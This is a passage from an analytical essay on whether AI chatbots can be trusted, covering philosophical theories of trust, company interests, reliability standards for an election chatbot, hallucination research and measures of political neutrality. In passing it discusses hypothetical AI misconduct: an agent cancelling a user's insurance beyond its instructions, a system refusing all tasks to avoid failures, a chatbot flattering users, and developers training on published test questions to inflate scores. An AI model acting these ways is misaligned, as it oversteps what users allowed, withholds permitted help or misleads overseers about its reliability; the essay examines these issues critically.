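In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) focus on what would make a machine deserve trust rather than on the person who trusts it. They reject premise 1 because they think goodwill is too human a requirement. It makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer wouldn't change if the car had no will. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that machines have obligations of a sort because they have functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that fails to beat at a normal rate is malfunctioning, so obligations of this sort don't require a promise.

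An artefact can get its function from its designer's intentions or from the benefits that explain why artefacts of its type still exist. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection system that misses simple tumours because its designer never equipped it to find them. The system works as designed, but such systems exist because they find tumours, so it doesn't do what it should and is less trustworthy than one that finds simple tumours. If a machine's commitments came only from its design, as one might suppose when adapting Hawley's account, the two systems would be equally trustworthy.

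Trustworthiness comes in degrees on this account. Calling a system "trustworthy" means that it passes a threshold, which depends partly on the speakers' practical interests. Simion and Kelp give the example of a physician, whose patients may care about different duties than the hospital's stakeholders do. The duty to explain also varies. A system that scores mortgage applicants probably owes them reasons, because they need to know how to improve their score, while a system that detects tumours may owe patients much less explanation. A city can therefore use the theory to work out what kind of thing to look for in its housing chatbot, but people still have to decide which duties matter and how well the chatbot must perform them.

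Fei Song objected that an account like this would absurdly allow machines to betray us. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply with another of Hawley's examples, in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to say that he should. You can, however, say that a machine with a function should work. If that is what separates trust from reliance, machines meet the requirement and premise 2 fails. Kelp and Simion add that people constantly say they trust a well-kept car and distrust a battered one, so anyone who denies that this is trust must explain why so many speakers are mistaken. Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, opposes applying the idea of trust to relations between people and AI, but acknowledges the objection that this denies an attitude some people really have.

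Saying that a machine should do something implies less than saying that a person should, though. A kettle should boil water, but if it doesn't, the owner complains to the shop or the manufacturer and doesn't hold the kettle responsible.

J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a more awkward problem. YouTube's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and it might perform that function perfectly by promoting conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, since trustworthiness is primarily trustworthiness to do a particular thing. This answer is consistent but gives users little reassurance. If a company kept a chatbot on the market because people enjoyed its flattery, flattering them could become one of its functions. Users would need to know what the chatbot was for, and the company might have reasons not to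 disclose it.

### Whose interests a chatbot serves

The security expert Bruce Schneier centres his case against trusting AI on hidden interests of this kind. *Can You Trust AI?*, a 2023 essay he wrote with a data scientist and published on Schneier on Security, begins with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. When asked whether Amazon was a monopoly, Alexa replied that it didn't know, though users could easily get it to criticise other technology companies.

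Companies already shape search results and social media feeds to suit themselves, and Schneier and his co-author expect this to be harder to notice in conversation. Talking to an assistant will increasingly resemble a relationship, especially if it plans people's trips, negotiates for them or acts as their therapist. In Baier's terms, users may start to expect a friend's goodwill from a company's service. The hotel an assistant recommends may be the best one or the one that paid its developer.

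Sanders and Schneier (2023), in *Can We Build Trustworthy AI?*, say the problem is who owns the technology. They argue that Google's search engine got worse as the company came to depend on advertising, and that Amazon's marketplace filled with poor products whose sellers had paid for prominence. Their remedy is to give users control. A trustworthy assistant would run on the user's own device or on a cloud service the user controls, show when it was searching the web or rewriting a request, and let the user choose what data it learned from.

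Neither essay documents a chatbot recommending a hotel for money, and Alexa's answer might have reflected a lawyer's caution about a disputed legal question. In the voting study, only some models favoured their owners' social media sites. But the argument doesn't depend on proven corruption. Baier thinks reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in someone's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. A company with an undisclosed stake in the answer gives the user a reason to expect indifference.

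Owners' interests also weaken Boyd's suggestion that people who feel surrounded by deceivers might trust a chatbot precisely because it has no intentions, good or bad. Even if the chatbot has none, the company that trains it does. Boyd grants that a chatbot can be only as neutral as the material it draws on. This is also a problem for Sanders and Schneier, because someone who runs a model at home avoids the developer's later instructions but still gets whatever slant the model acquired in training.

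Even if a chatbot is not a proper object of trust, the company behind it may be. Ryan argues that eBay's customers rely on its website and algorithms but can trust the company and its staff. Song argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every component works.

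It may also be impossible to trust a company in the full sense. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) reports that Hawley was sceptical because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance didn't apply to groups. If she was right, trusting OpenAI may amount to little more than relying on its incentives and its record. In Baier's example of a shopkeeper, customers can count on his wish for profit to make him guard against poison, and they can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that doesn't cost him profits. A chatbot company similarly has a commercial reason to fix errors that drive customers away, but much less reason to fix a slant that they enjoy.

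### Chatbots that make promises

Ryan limited his argument to AI built for specific tasks and set aside more general systems as speculative. Chatbots now handle many tasks that nobody specifically designed them for. Companies also sell AI agents, which can spend hours writing software or arranging a trip with little supervision. Jones explicitly allowed for artificial agents, so premise 2 needs a better defence than a comparison with shelves and sprinklers.

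Suppose someone moving to a new state asks an agent to handle the paperwork, including voter registration. The agent replies that it will submit the form before the deadline, and the user stops thinking about it. This looks more like Hawley's planned lunch than her colleague's leftovers, because the agent has invited the user to depend on it. But if the form never goes in, the agent has nothing at stake. It can generate an apology, but it loses nothing by doing so and cannot compensate the user. Under the assurance theory, a promise from a speaker that cannot take responsibility is at most a prediction. The company might be making a real commitment through its agent, as an airline does through an automatic booking confirmation, but then the company has to keep it.

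Hawley's account still suggests a useful test. She thought trustworthy people take care not to promise more than they can do. A developer can measure how often an agent does what it has agreed to do, and can train it to turn down tasks beyond its ability. But an agent that refused everything would not be trustworthy, as Simion and Kelp point out with the example of a self-driving car that breaks no commitments because it never agrees to take anyone anywhere.

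Jones's later work makes the case harder to settle. She described a trustworthy person as someone who treats the fact that others are counting on them as a reason to act. A developer could build an agent that checks its work more thoroughly when a user mentions that a lot depends on it. Ryan would say this isn't enough, because nothing matters to the machine and so nothing can motivate it. Someone who cares only about how the agent responds might think it is. Watching the agent work would not resolve the disagreement, since it could behave the same way whether or not anything mattered to it.

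Users hand over more when a task is long. Baier analyses trust as letting someone look after a thing you value, with some discretion about how to do it. An alarm clock has no discretion, but an agent working for hours makes many choices that its user never sees. Baier illustrates the limits of discretion with a babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents left him in charge of the child, not the decoration. An agent that cancelled a user's old insurance policy when asked only to compare new ones would be making the same mistake. Even a machine with goodwill would therefore need to stay within its instructions, and a tester can check whether it does without knowing whether it has a mind.

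### Evidence and responsibility

Kelp and Simion think it matters that people can call AI trustworthy. Some systems already diagnose certain cancers much better than human doctors do, and patients who don't trust them may refuse to rely on them. But a patient could accept a diagnosis because the system has a good record, without believing that it cares about anyone. O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, expected competent people with the same evidence to reach similar judgements about reliability, but not to agree about where to place their trust. That makes reliability a better basis for a public standard. An assessor can measure how often a chatbot fails, at which tasks and for which users, but has no comparable way to measure its goodwill.

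Ryan also fears that calling AI trustworthy will divert responsibility for its failures from the people who develop and use it. Andreas Matthias had argued that when a machine learns and acts for itself, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly blamed for what it does. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision. He accepts that holding companies responsible may make them more cautious and slow them down.

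Simion and Kelp's theory doesn't conflict with this. A cancer-detection system can fail in its obligations, in their sense, but it cannot pay damages to the patient whose tumour it missed. A chatbot cannot restore the vote of someone who followed its advice and missed a deadline. Whichever theory of trust is right, that voter can seek a remedy only from people and institutions, such as the developer or a business that built its service on the model. Even then, someone must have made them answerable.

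## The case that a chatbot can meet a stated standard of reliability

A tester can count a chatbot's wrong answers without settling whether anyone can trust a machine. On this approach, a chatbot is trustworthy for a given task and setting if it fails no more often than a stated limit. Asking whether chatbots in general are trustworthy is then not very useful, because the answer depends on the particular chatbot and its use, as it does with medicines.

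Regulators approve a medicine for specific conditions, doses and patients. A drug that is safe enough for an adult with a serious infection may not be safe enough for a pregnant woman with a mild one. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe set stricter limits for failures that would do more damage. They require that a fault that could destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, but they allow minor faults to be far more frequent. Passengers rely on airliners without believing that they are perfect or have good intentions.

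### What a standard has to specify

Suppose Arizona's election office wants to put a chatbot on its website to explain how to vote. A rule that the chatbot "must be accurate" would be useless, because two honest testers could disagree about whether it had passed. A usable standard would have to specify at least the following:

- The task: the chatbot explains how to register, vote and fix a problem with a ballot, but does not compare candidates.
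- The users and setting: voters write in their own words, in English or Spanish, on the office's website.
- The kind of error: an answer fails if a voter who followed it could lose their vote. A misspelt street name doesn't count.
- The maximum rate: no more than 1 answer in 1,000 fails, in either language.
- The confidence: a chatbot with a worse error rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.
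- What happens after an update: the result lapses when the developer changes the model, the office changes its instructions or the legislature changes the law.

Without the words "in either language," a chatbot could meet a limit of 1 error in 1,000 answers overall while getting 1 in every 100 Spanish answers wrong. This would happen if nine-tenths of the questions came in English and it made no errors on those.

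The office would also need a limit on refusals, since a chatbot could avoid every mistake by refusing to answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that most people find easy and counted every refusal as a failure because the questions were harmless. This lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on their main measure by about four percentage points. For the election office, though, a refusal that sends the voter to the right county official might be a good answer.

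### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is *p*, and a tester asks it *n* questions, each drawn independently from the questions that voters ask. The chance that the chatbot answers all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, this chance is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 5%, and it is even smaller if the error rate is higher.

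To find the general rule, set the chance of a flawless test to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* answers without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Flawless answers needed | Errors a day at that rate, with a billion questions a day |
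|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |

Most existing tests are too small to support a strict standard. In the voting study by de la Fuente and colleagues, each model answered only 150 factual questions in each language. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the error rate was below about 2%, and only if the questions had been a random sample. In Kelly and colleagues' study, several models gave at least one right answer in each of the 136 groups of questions. The researchers still put the lower limit for the true share of such groups at 97.3%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the rule of three.

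A test that allows no errors can also fail good chatbots. One with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would answer 3,000 questions without a mistake only about 22% of the time. The tester could instead allow one error and ask about 4,700 questions, or allow two and ask about 6,300. Repeated attempts make the test too easy to pass. A chatbot with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the no-error test each time, so a developer who could take it fourteen times, with fresh questions, would have about an even chance of passing at least once. The standard therefore has to specify how many attempts a developer gets, and the tester has to report the failures.

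The number of test answers needed grows quickly when the standard applies to each group separately. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in both languages for each of Arizona's 15 counties, the office would need 90,000 answers without an error, and someone who knows election law would have to check them or check the software that graded them.

Aircraft makers face a much worse version of this problem. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody proves an airliner's safety just by flying it. Engineers also test the parts, calculate how failures could combine, and add backups. Researchers don't yet understand the inside of a language model well enough to do the same calculation, but engineers can add backups around it. Suppose the election office's chatbot gave a wrong deadline once in 1,000 answers, and a separate program checked every date against an official list and missed one wrong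 date in 100. Voters would then get a wrong deadline in only one answer in 100,000.

That calculation works only if the check doesn't tend to fail on the same questions as the chatbot, as a second chatbot might. In one group of questions from Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of a spatial puzzle, though they rarely failed on the other three. An official list of dates would probably be a better check than another company's model.

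### What a flawless test leaves open

The rule of three applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Suppose the office tested its chatbot only on common questions, which make up 95% of what voters ask, and the chatbot made no mistakes. If it got half of the other 5% wrong, its overall error rate would be 2.5%, or 25 times the limit. The unusual questions may also come from the voters who most need help, such as those who have just moved between counties or whose signatures have changed after an illness.

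Test questions can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the error rates they found are probably higher than people would see in everyday use. But if a developer trains a model on questions from a published test, its score will be too high. To guard against this, Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that tested chatbots before the midterms, took its questions word for word from Google's most popular search suggestions. These questions are closer to real use than ones a researcher makes up, though people may write to a chatbot differently from how they search, as Adam Johnson did when he told ChatGPT about his politics first.

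Asking the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either. A tester who asks a chatbot 100 questions 30 times each gets 3,000 answers but learns about only 100 questions. Even if the chatbot gets all of them right, it could still answer wrongly on up to about 3% of the questions that voters might ask. Repetition helps catch occasional slips, but in Kelly and colleagues' test, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

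Updates weaken the evidence further, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions, but had to leave it out of the main test because Google had by then retired it and was sending requests for it to the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. A business that had tested its service on the older model could have ended up using the newer one without changing anything itself.

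A model can behave differently when someone changes its settings. Developers let customers choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and less reasoning is cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly every time on 92% of Kelly and colleagues' groups of questions at its highest reasoning setting, but on only 74% at its lowest. A standard for the election office's chatbot would have to specify this setting or require a new test when it changed.

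The office could reduce the work of retesting by giving the old and new versions the same questions and having people check only the answers whose meaning had changed. This would catch new mistakes on those questions but not on others. It would also miss unchanged answers that a change in the law had made wrong, so the office would have to update the answer key first.

### Whether false answers are unavoidable

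Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a "hallucination". Some have tried to prove that no model can avoid hallucinating. If they are right, no model can meet a standard of zero errors, but a model may still be able to meet a standard of 1 error in 1,000.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gave an early proof that no language model can learn every possible set of correct answers, so a model that people use for all kinds of problems will sometimes be wrong. The proof assumes a formal world in which every question has a correct answer that a computer could work out, and it counts any departure from those answers as a hallucination.

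Such proofs start with a numbered list of all the models anyone could build and a numbered list of questions. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

The election office can learn very little from this proof, because it doesn't establish how often models would fail on questions that people ask. The models fail in the proof because the correct answers are chosen to defeat them, and "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. Suzuki, He and colleagues replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that such proofs cannot explain the errors people see in practice, because unavoidable errors can still be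 extremely rare. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes another case for inevitability, which assumes that models have to work in an open world, where nobody can list in advance everything they will encounter. That assumption fits a general chatbot better than one that answers questions about Arizona's ballots.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined how developers train and test models to find the causes of the models' errors. They asked DeepSeek's V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

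Their explanation begins with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose someone has a pile of statements, half of them true and half false, and has to sort them. A language model can do the sorting, by labelling a statement true if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. A model that rarely produced false statements would therefore also be a good sorter, so where sorting is hard, avoiding false statements must be hard too. Kalai and colleagues proved that

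error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid answers / number of wrong answers) − *δ*

The second term on the right is small when there are many possible wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for each person's birthday. The last term, *δ*, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones for a birthday missing from its training text. The researchers therefore predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. It will seldom get Einstein's wrong, because many documents mention it.

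The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. But hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished chatbot, because a developer can give up exact imitation of the text. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and having the system reply "I don't know" to everything else. The election office might accept a system that does only a little more than that.

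Post-training could teach a chatbot to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess.

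One proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be before answering, and to set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average by answering.

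Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the blame on public tests. But developers don't have to train their models to do well on those tests, and could use their own penalties. Abstaining also works only if a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that the confidence of GPT-4, an early model, closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but not after later training.

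Models still seldom abstain when they should. In Kelly and colleagues' test, models declined to commit to a definite answer on only 4% of the questions they got wrong. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether the doubt was a useful warning.

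Abstaining may also do little about outdated information. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that the mathematical framework behind the birthday prediction treats whatever the source documents contain as fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces something that isn't in Wikipedia. A chatbot that repeats an old deadline from its training text therefore isn't hallucinating, and it may have no basis for abstaining. A newer source may have helped the five models that gave Arizona voters an outdated deadline more than a greater tendency to abstain.

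### How reliable chatbots are now

The most direct recent measure of consistency is a test that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. It has 136 groups of four similar questions. One question, for example, asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers put each question to every model six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row.

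The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they got all 16 answers right in 86% of the groups. Small differences in accuracy between models became large when every answer in a group had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29 points behind on whole groups.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra, with 97.8% accuracy, had made its mistakes at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92% because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. This is good for a standard because a tester can find a concentrated weakness, and a developer can fix it or warn users about it.

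Human testers working alone with pen and paper got about 91% of a sample of these easy questions right on one attempt, which is worse than the best models. The researchers didn't ask people to answer all four versions repeatedly, so they cannot say whether people are more consistent. Nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little for a chatbot that explains election rules in text. On groups without pictures, the nine highest-ranked models got everything right between 83% and 97% of the time. But the models had no access to search or other tools, so their scores don't directly predict how a chatbot with those tools would do.

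Results on voting questions are worse. In the test of seven services by Innovating for the Public Good, about 14% of answers on voting logistics contained errors. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three of these questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Across all election questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

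Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If so, the one-in-four figure may be out of date for Copilot, and only a new test could establish the current rate.

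Of those answers, 5.9% could have misled a voter, which is about 59 times the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the Arizona example. But a chatbot restricted to the election office's own pages would have an easier job than these services, which answer questions about almost anything. It might meet the standard, but the office would have to test it to find out.

News is harder to grade, because an answer can be accurate and still misrepresent its source. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC and other members. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major inaccuracies,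 including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which the EBU attributed largely to poor sourcing.

Those results date from October 2025, and the companies have since released much stronger models. The broadcasters had already seen some improvement since an earlier BBC study, though they cautioned that the two studies' main results weren't directly comparable. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since chatbots compete with them for audiences. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the 45% figure to call for tougher rules, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in an international survey were using chatbots for news. Nobody can responsibly estimate the current error rate from a year-old test, but the companies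 can't claim to have met a standard for news just because their models are newer.

### How much evidence is enough

The Arizona standard contains two numbers that no test can determine. The limit of 1 error in 1,000 is a judgement about how many errors voters should have to accept. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that more technical-looking choices, such as the choice of a 95% confidence level, are also partly moral.

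Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that, because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because being wrong about the drug could kill someone. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

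For a chatbot that suggests pet names, 95% confidence is more than enough. For one that tells voters how to save a rejected ballot, the election office might want 99%, which would raise the number of flawless answers required from about 3,000 to about 4,600. But during the extra testing, voters may turn to a general chatbot with a higher error rate, or give up.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. They should say how probable a hypothesis is and leave the value judgments to whoever acts on it. He pointed out that the same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and that a mistake about its safety would be much worse for the children. No single level of evidence is therefore right for every use.

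Applied to chatbots, Jeffrey's view implies that a tester should publish the error rate and its uncertainty rather than a verdict of "safe" or "trustworthy". The election office could then decide whether the rate was low enough for its purpose, and a newspaper could decide differently. Kalai and colleagues' scoring method similarly lets whoever sets the task choose the level of confidence. They say the penalty for a mistake would ideally reflect the harm it does, but that this is impractical for a general test because the harm differs between uses and users.

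Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a 95% probability for a hypothesis has accepted another hypothesis, that 95% is the right figure, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey didn't think that having a degree of confidence required accepting a further hypothesis about it. Even if Jeffrey was right, someone still has to choose the test questions and decide how to mark the answers.

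Heather Douglas developed this point in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She described how groups of pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of cancers. Counting a borderline case as cancer risks regulating a chemical too strictly, while not counting it risks leaving people unprotected. Pathologists make those choices before anyone calculates a probability from the slides.

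People who grade chatbots also face borderline cases. An answer might give the right deadline for returning a ballot but leave out that the ballot must arrive by then, not just be posted. If graders pass the answer, they risk letting a harmful chatbot through, but failing it could keep a useful one from voters. Publishing the marking rules and the disputed answers would let others recalculate the error rate using different judgements, which preserves much of what Jeffrey wanted.

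Douglas also argues that values can properly affect how much evidence people demand but are not evidence themselves. An election office that badly wants a Spanish-language service could reasonably accept a smaller test to offer one before the election, but it could not treat the need for the service as a reason to believe that the chatbot makes fewer mistakes.

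## Whether political opponents can agree on what a fair answer is

A tester can check an AI system's answer about a ballot deadline against Arizona law, but there is no similar reference for whether abortion should be legal. People who think political neutrality is hopeless expect any answer to such a question to look slanted to at least one side. That is partly a factual claim, which researchers can test by showing the same answer to people on both sides and asking what they think of it.

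### Maximum equal approval

Stray's definition of neutrality, maximum equal approval, is designed for such a test. Stray proposed it partly because a simpler definition fails. Under that definition, a chatbot is neutral if talking to it doesn't change people's political opinions. A developer could train for this by measuring how conversations shift voting intentions and adjusting the model until the shift disappeared, but the model could then learn to withhold good arguments because they are likely to change people's minds.

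Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, start from approval instead. Take a question that divides people into two camps, and several possible answers to it. People in each camp say how far they approve of each answer. Averaging their replies on a scale from 0 to 1 gives every answer two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The researchers then discard any answer that another one beats, either by scoring higher with both camps or by scoring higher with one and equally well with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving along it pleases one camp more and the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier whose two scores are closest together:

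neutral answer = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Here are some invented scores for a question about moving police funding to social services:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the move | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Argues against it | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Gives both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
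| Declines to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

The refusal has no gap, but it isn't neutral by this definition, because both camps prefer the answer that gives both cases. That answer also has the smallest gap of the three on the frontier.

There are other ways to measure the gap, such as taking the ratio of the two scores or choosing the answer whose lower score is highest. In theory the choice makes no difference. Small changes of wording can produce almost endlessly many answers, so the frontier should be a nearly unbroken curve along which one score falls as the other rises. If some answers favour each camp, the curve passes through exactly one point where the two camps approve equally, and that point is the best by every measure. The results could differ when there are only a few answers to compare, but in the researchers' own data they were very similar.

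Stray and colleagues give several reasons for calling this point neutral. John Stuart Mill wanted people to meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", which favours answers that present both cases well. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on would have little reason to accept a rule that pleased one side at the other's expense. A more practical reason comes from research on conflict mediation, where neutrality helps a mediator keep the trust of both parties. Stray and colleagues want people who disagree to share at least some sources of information. They don't think every AI system must be neutral, and they acknowledge that a mediator with close ties to the conflict can sometimes succeed.

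Giving each camp equal weight is open to challenge. If 90% of people hold one view, the other 10% still have as much say over the answer. Another long-standing criticism, which the researchers associate with the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, is that treating unequal parties alike preserves the inequality. They reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, so equal weight helps it, and that people disagree about which side has the power. Equal weight does not help a large but powerless group, however, and the researchers accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

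### What opponents approved of

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, including gun control, deportation and the minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral ones ("Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?") to angry ones from either side. They collected eight answers of about 150 words to each of the 200 questions, or 1,600 in all. Five of the eight answers to each question were the default responses of five models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence or two on the trade-offs.

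The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, first gave their own position on four of the issues. They then read one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. On the researchers' scale, 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing, and 0.75 means agreeing but not strongly.

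On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, the best kinds reached 0.70 with both. Balanced answers averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. They were the best compromise on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other kind was best on more than three.

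One-sided answers had approval scores of about 0.75 among people whose views they matched and under 0.50 among everyone else. Balanced answers scored about 0.06 lower with the first group and about 0.21 higher with the second. The default responses of four of the five models, by contrast, pleased liberals more than conservatives. A developer could probably get more balanced answers by asking for them in the system prompt, as the researchers did with GPT-5.4.

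These results suggest that opponents can sometimes accept the same answer, but the acceptance is modest. An average of 0.60 is closer to indifference than to agreement. It could mean that 40% of people approve and the rest have no opinion, or that 60% strongly approve and 40% strongly disapprove. The scores are also averages for kinds of answer across ten questions. Only about 19 people read each answer, too few to show that both sides would accept it.

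When people rated whether an answer was fair, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower on average than answers that argued only the rater's side. People apparently find a one-sided answer about as fair as a balanced one if it takes their side, which is why the definition of a fair answer has to take both camps' views into account. Psychologists have long known of a related pattern, the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions see even-handed news coverage as biased against them.

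Balanced answers did much worse on some issues than they did on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. On cutting police funding, liberals' approval was 14% lower. The researchers attribute these losses to people objecting to the other side appearing at all, since every balanced answer gave each side a paragraph. But the same model wrote both paragraphs, and it could have argued one side better than the other even at equal length. Its answers arguing the conservative case did well with conservatives across the 20 issues, which is some evidence against this. Participants' comments are stronger evidence for the researchers' explanation. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

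The setting was also easier than ordinary use in some ways, because people were judging answers to strangers' questions. Someone who has typed an angry question may be less patient with the reply. Answers to emotionally or politically charged questions did score lower. Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. More than half were women, and their average age was 40. The method should work in countries with other political divisions, but only a survey there would show whether opponents agree as often.

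It at least avoids placing every dispute on a single left-right scale. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues, and views on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the usual division poorly. The same person can therefore be grouped with liberals for one answer and conservatives for the next.

### More than two views

Two camps may still be too few. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many different views an answer represents. The "Overton window" is a term for the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the name "Overton pluralism" for the ideal of a model that presents every reasonable answer in that range. Poole-Dayan's team turned the ideal into a number, the OvertonScore. For each question, they calculate

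coverage = number of views the answer represents / number of views in the window

and then average over all the questions.

To find the views, the researchers asked 1,208 Americans to write down their opinions and vote on what other participants had written. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one view. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. An answer covered a view if the group holding that view gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

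A question on gun control produced six views. An answer that represented only two of them, the call for stricter laws (supported by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by how many people hold it, and would give the same answer about 0.66.

Across 60 questions, the eight models, all now out of date, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Combining the best coverage of each view from any of the models raised the score to only 0.69. On the weighted score, the models averaged 0.48, while answers that satisfied only the largest group every time would have scored 0.52.

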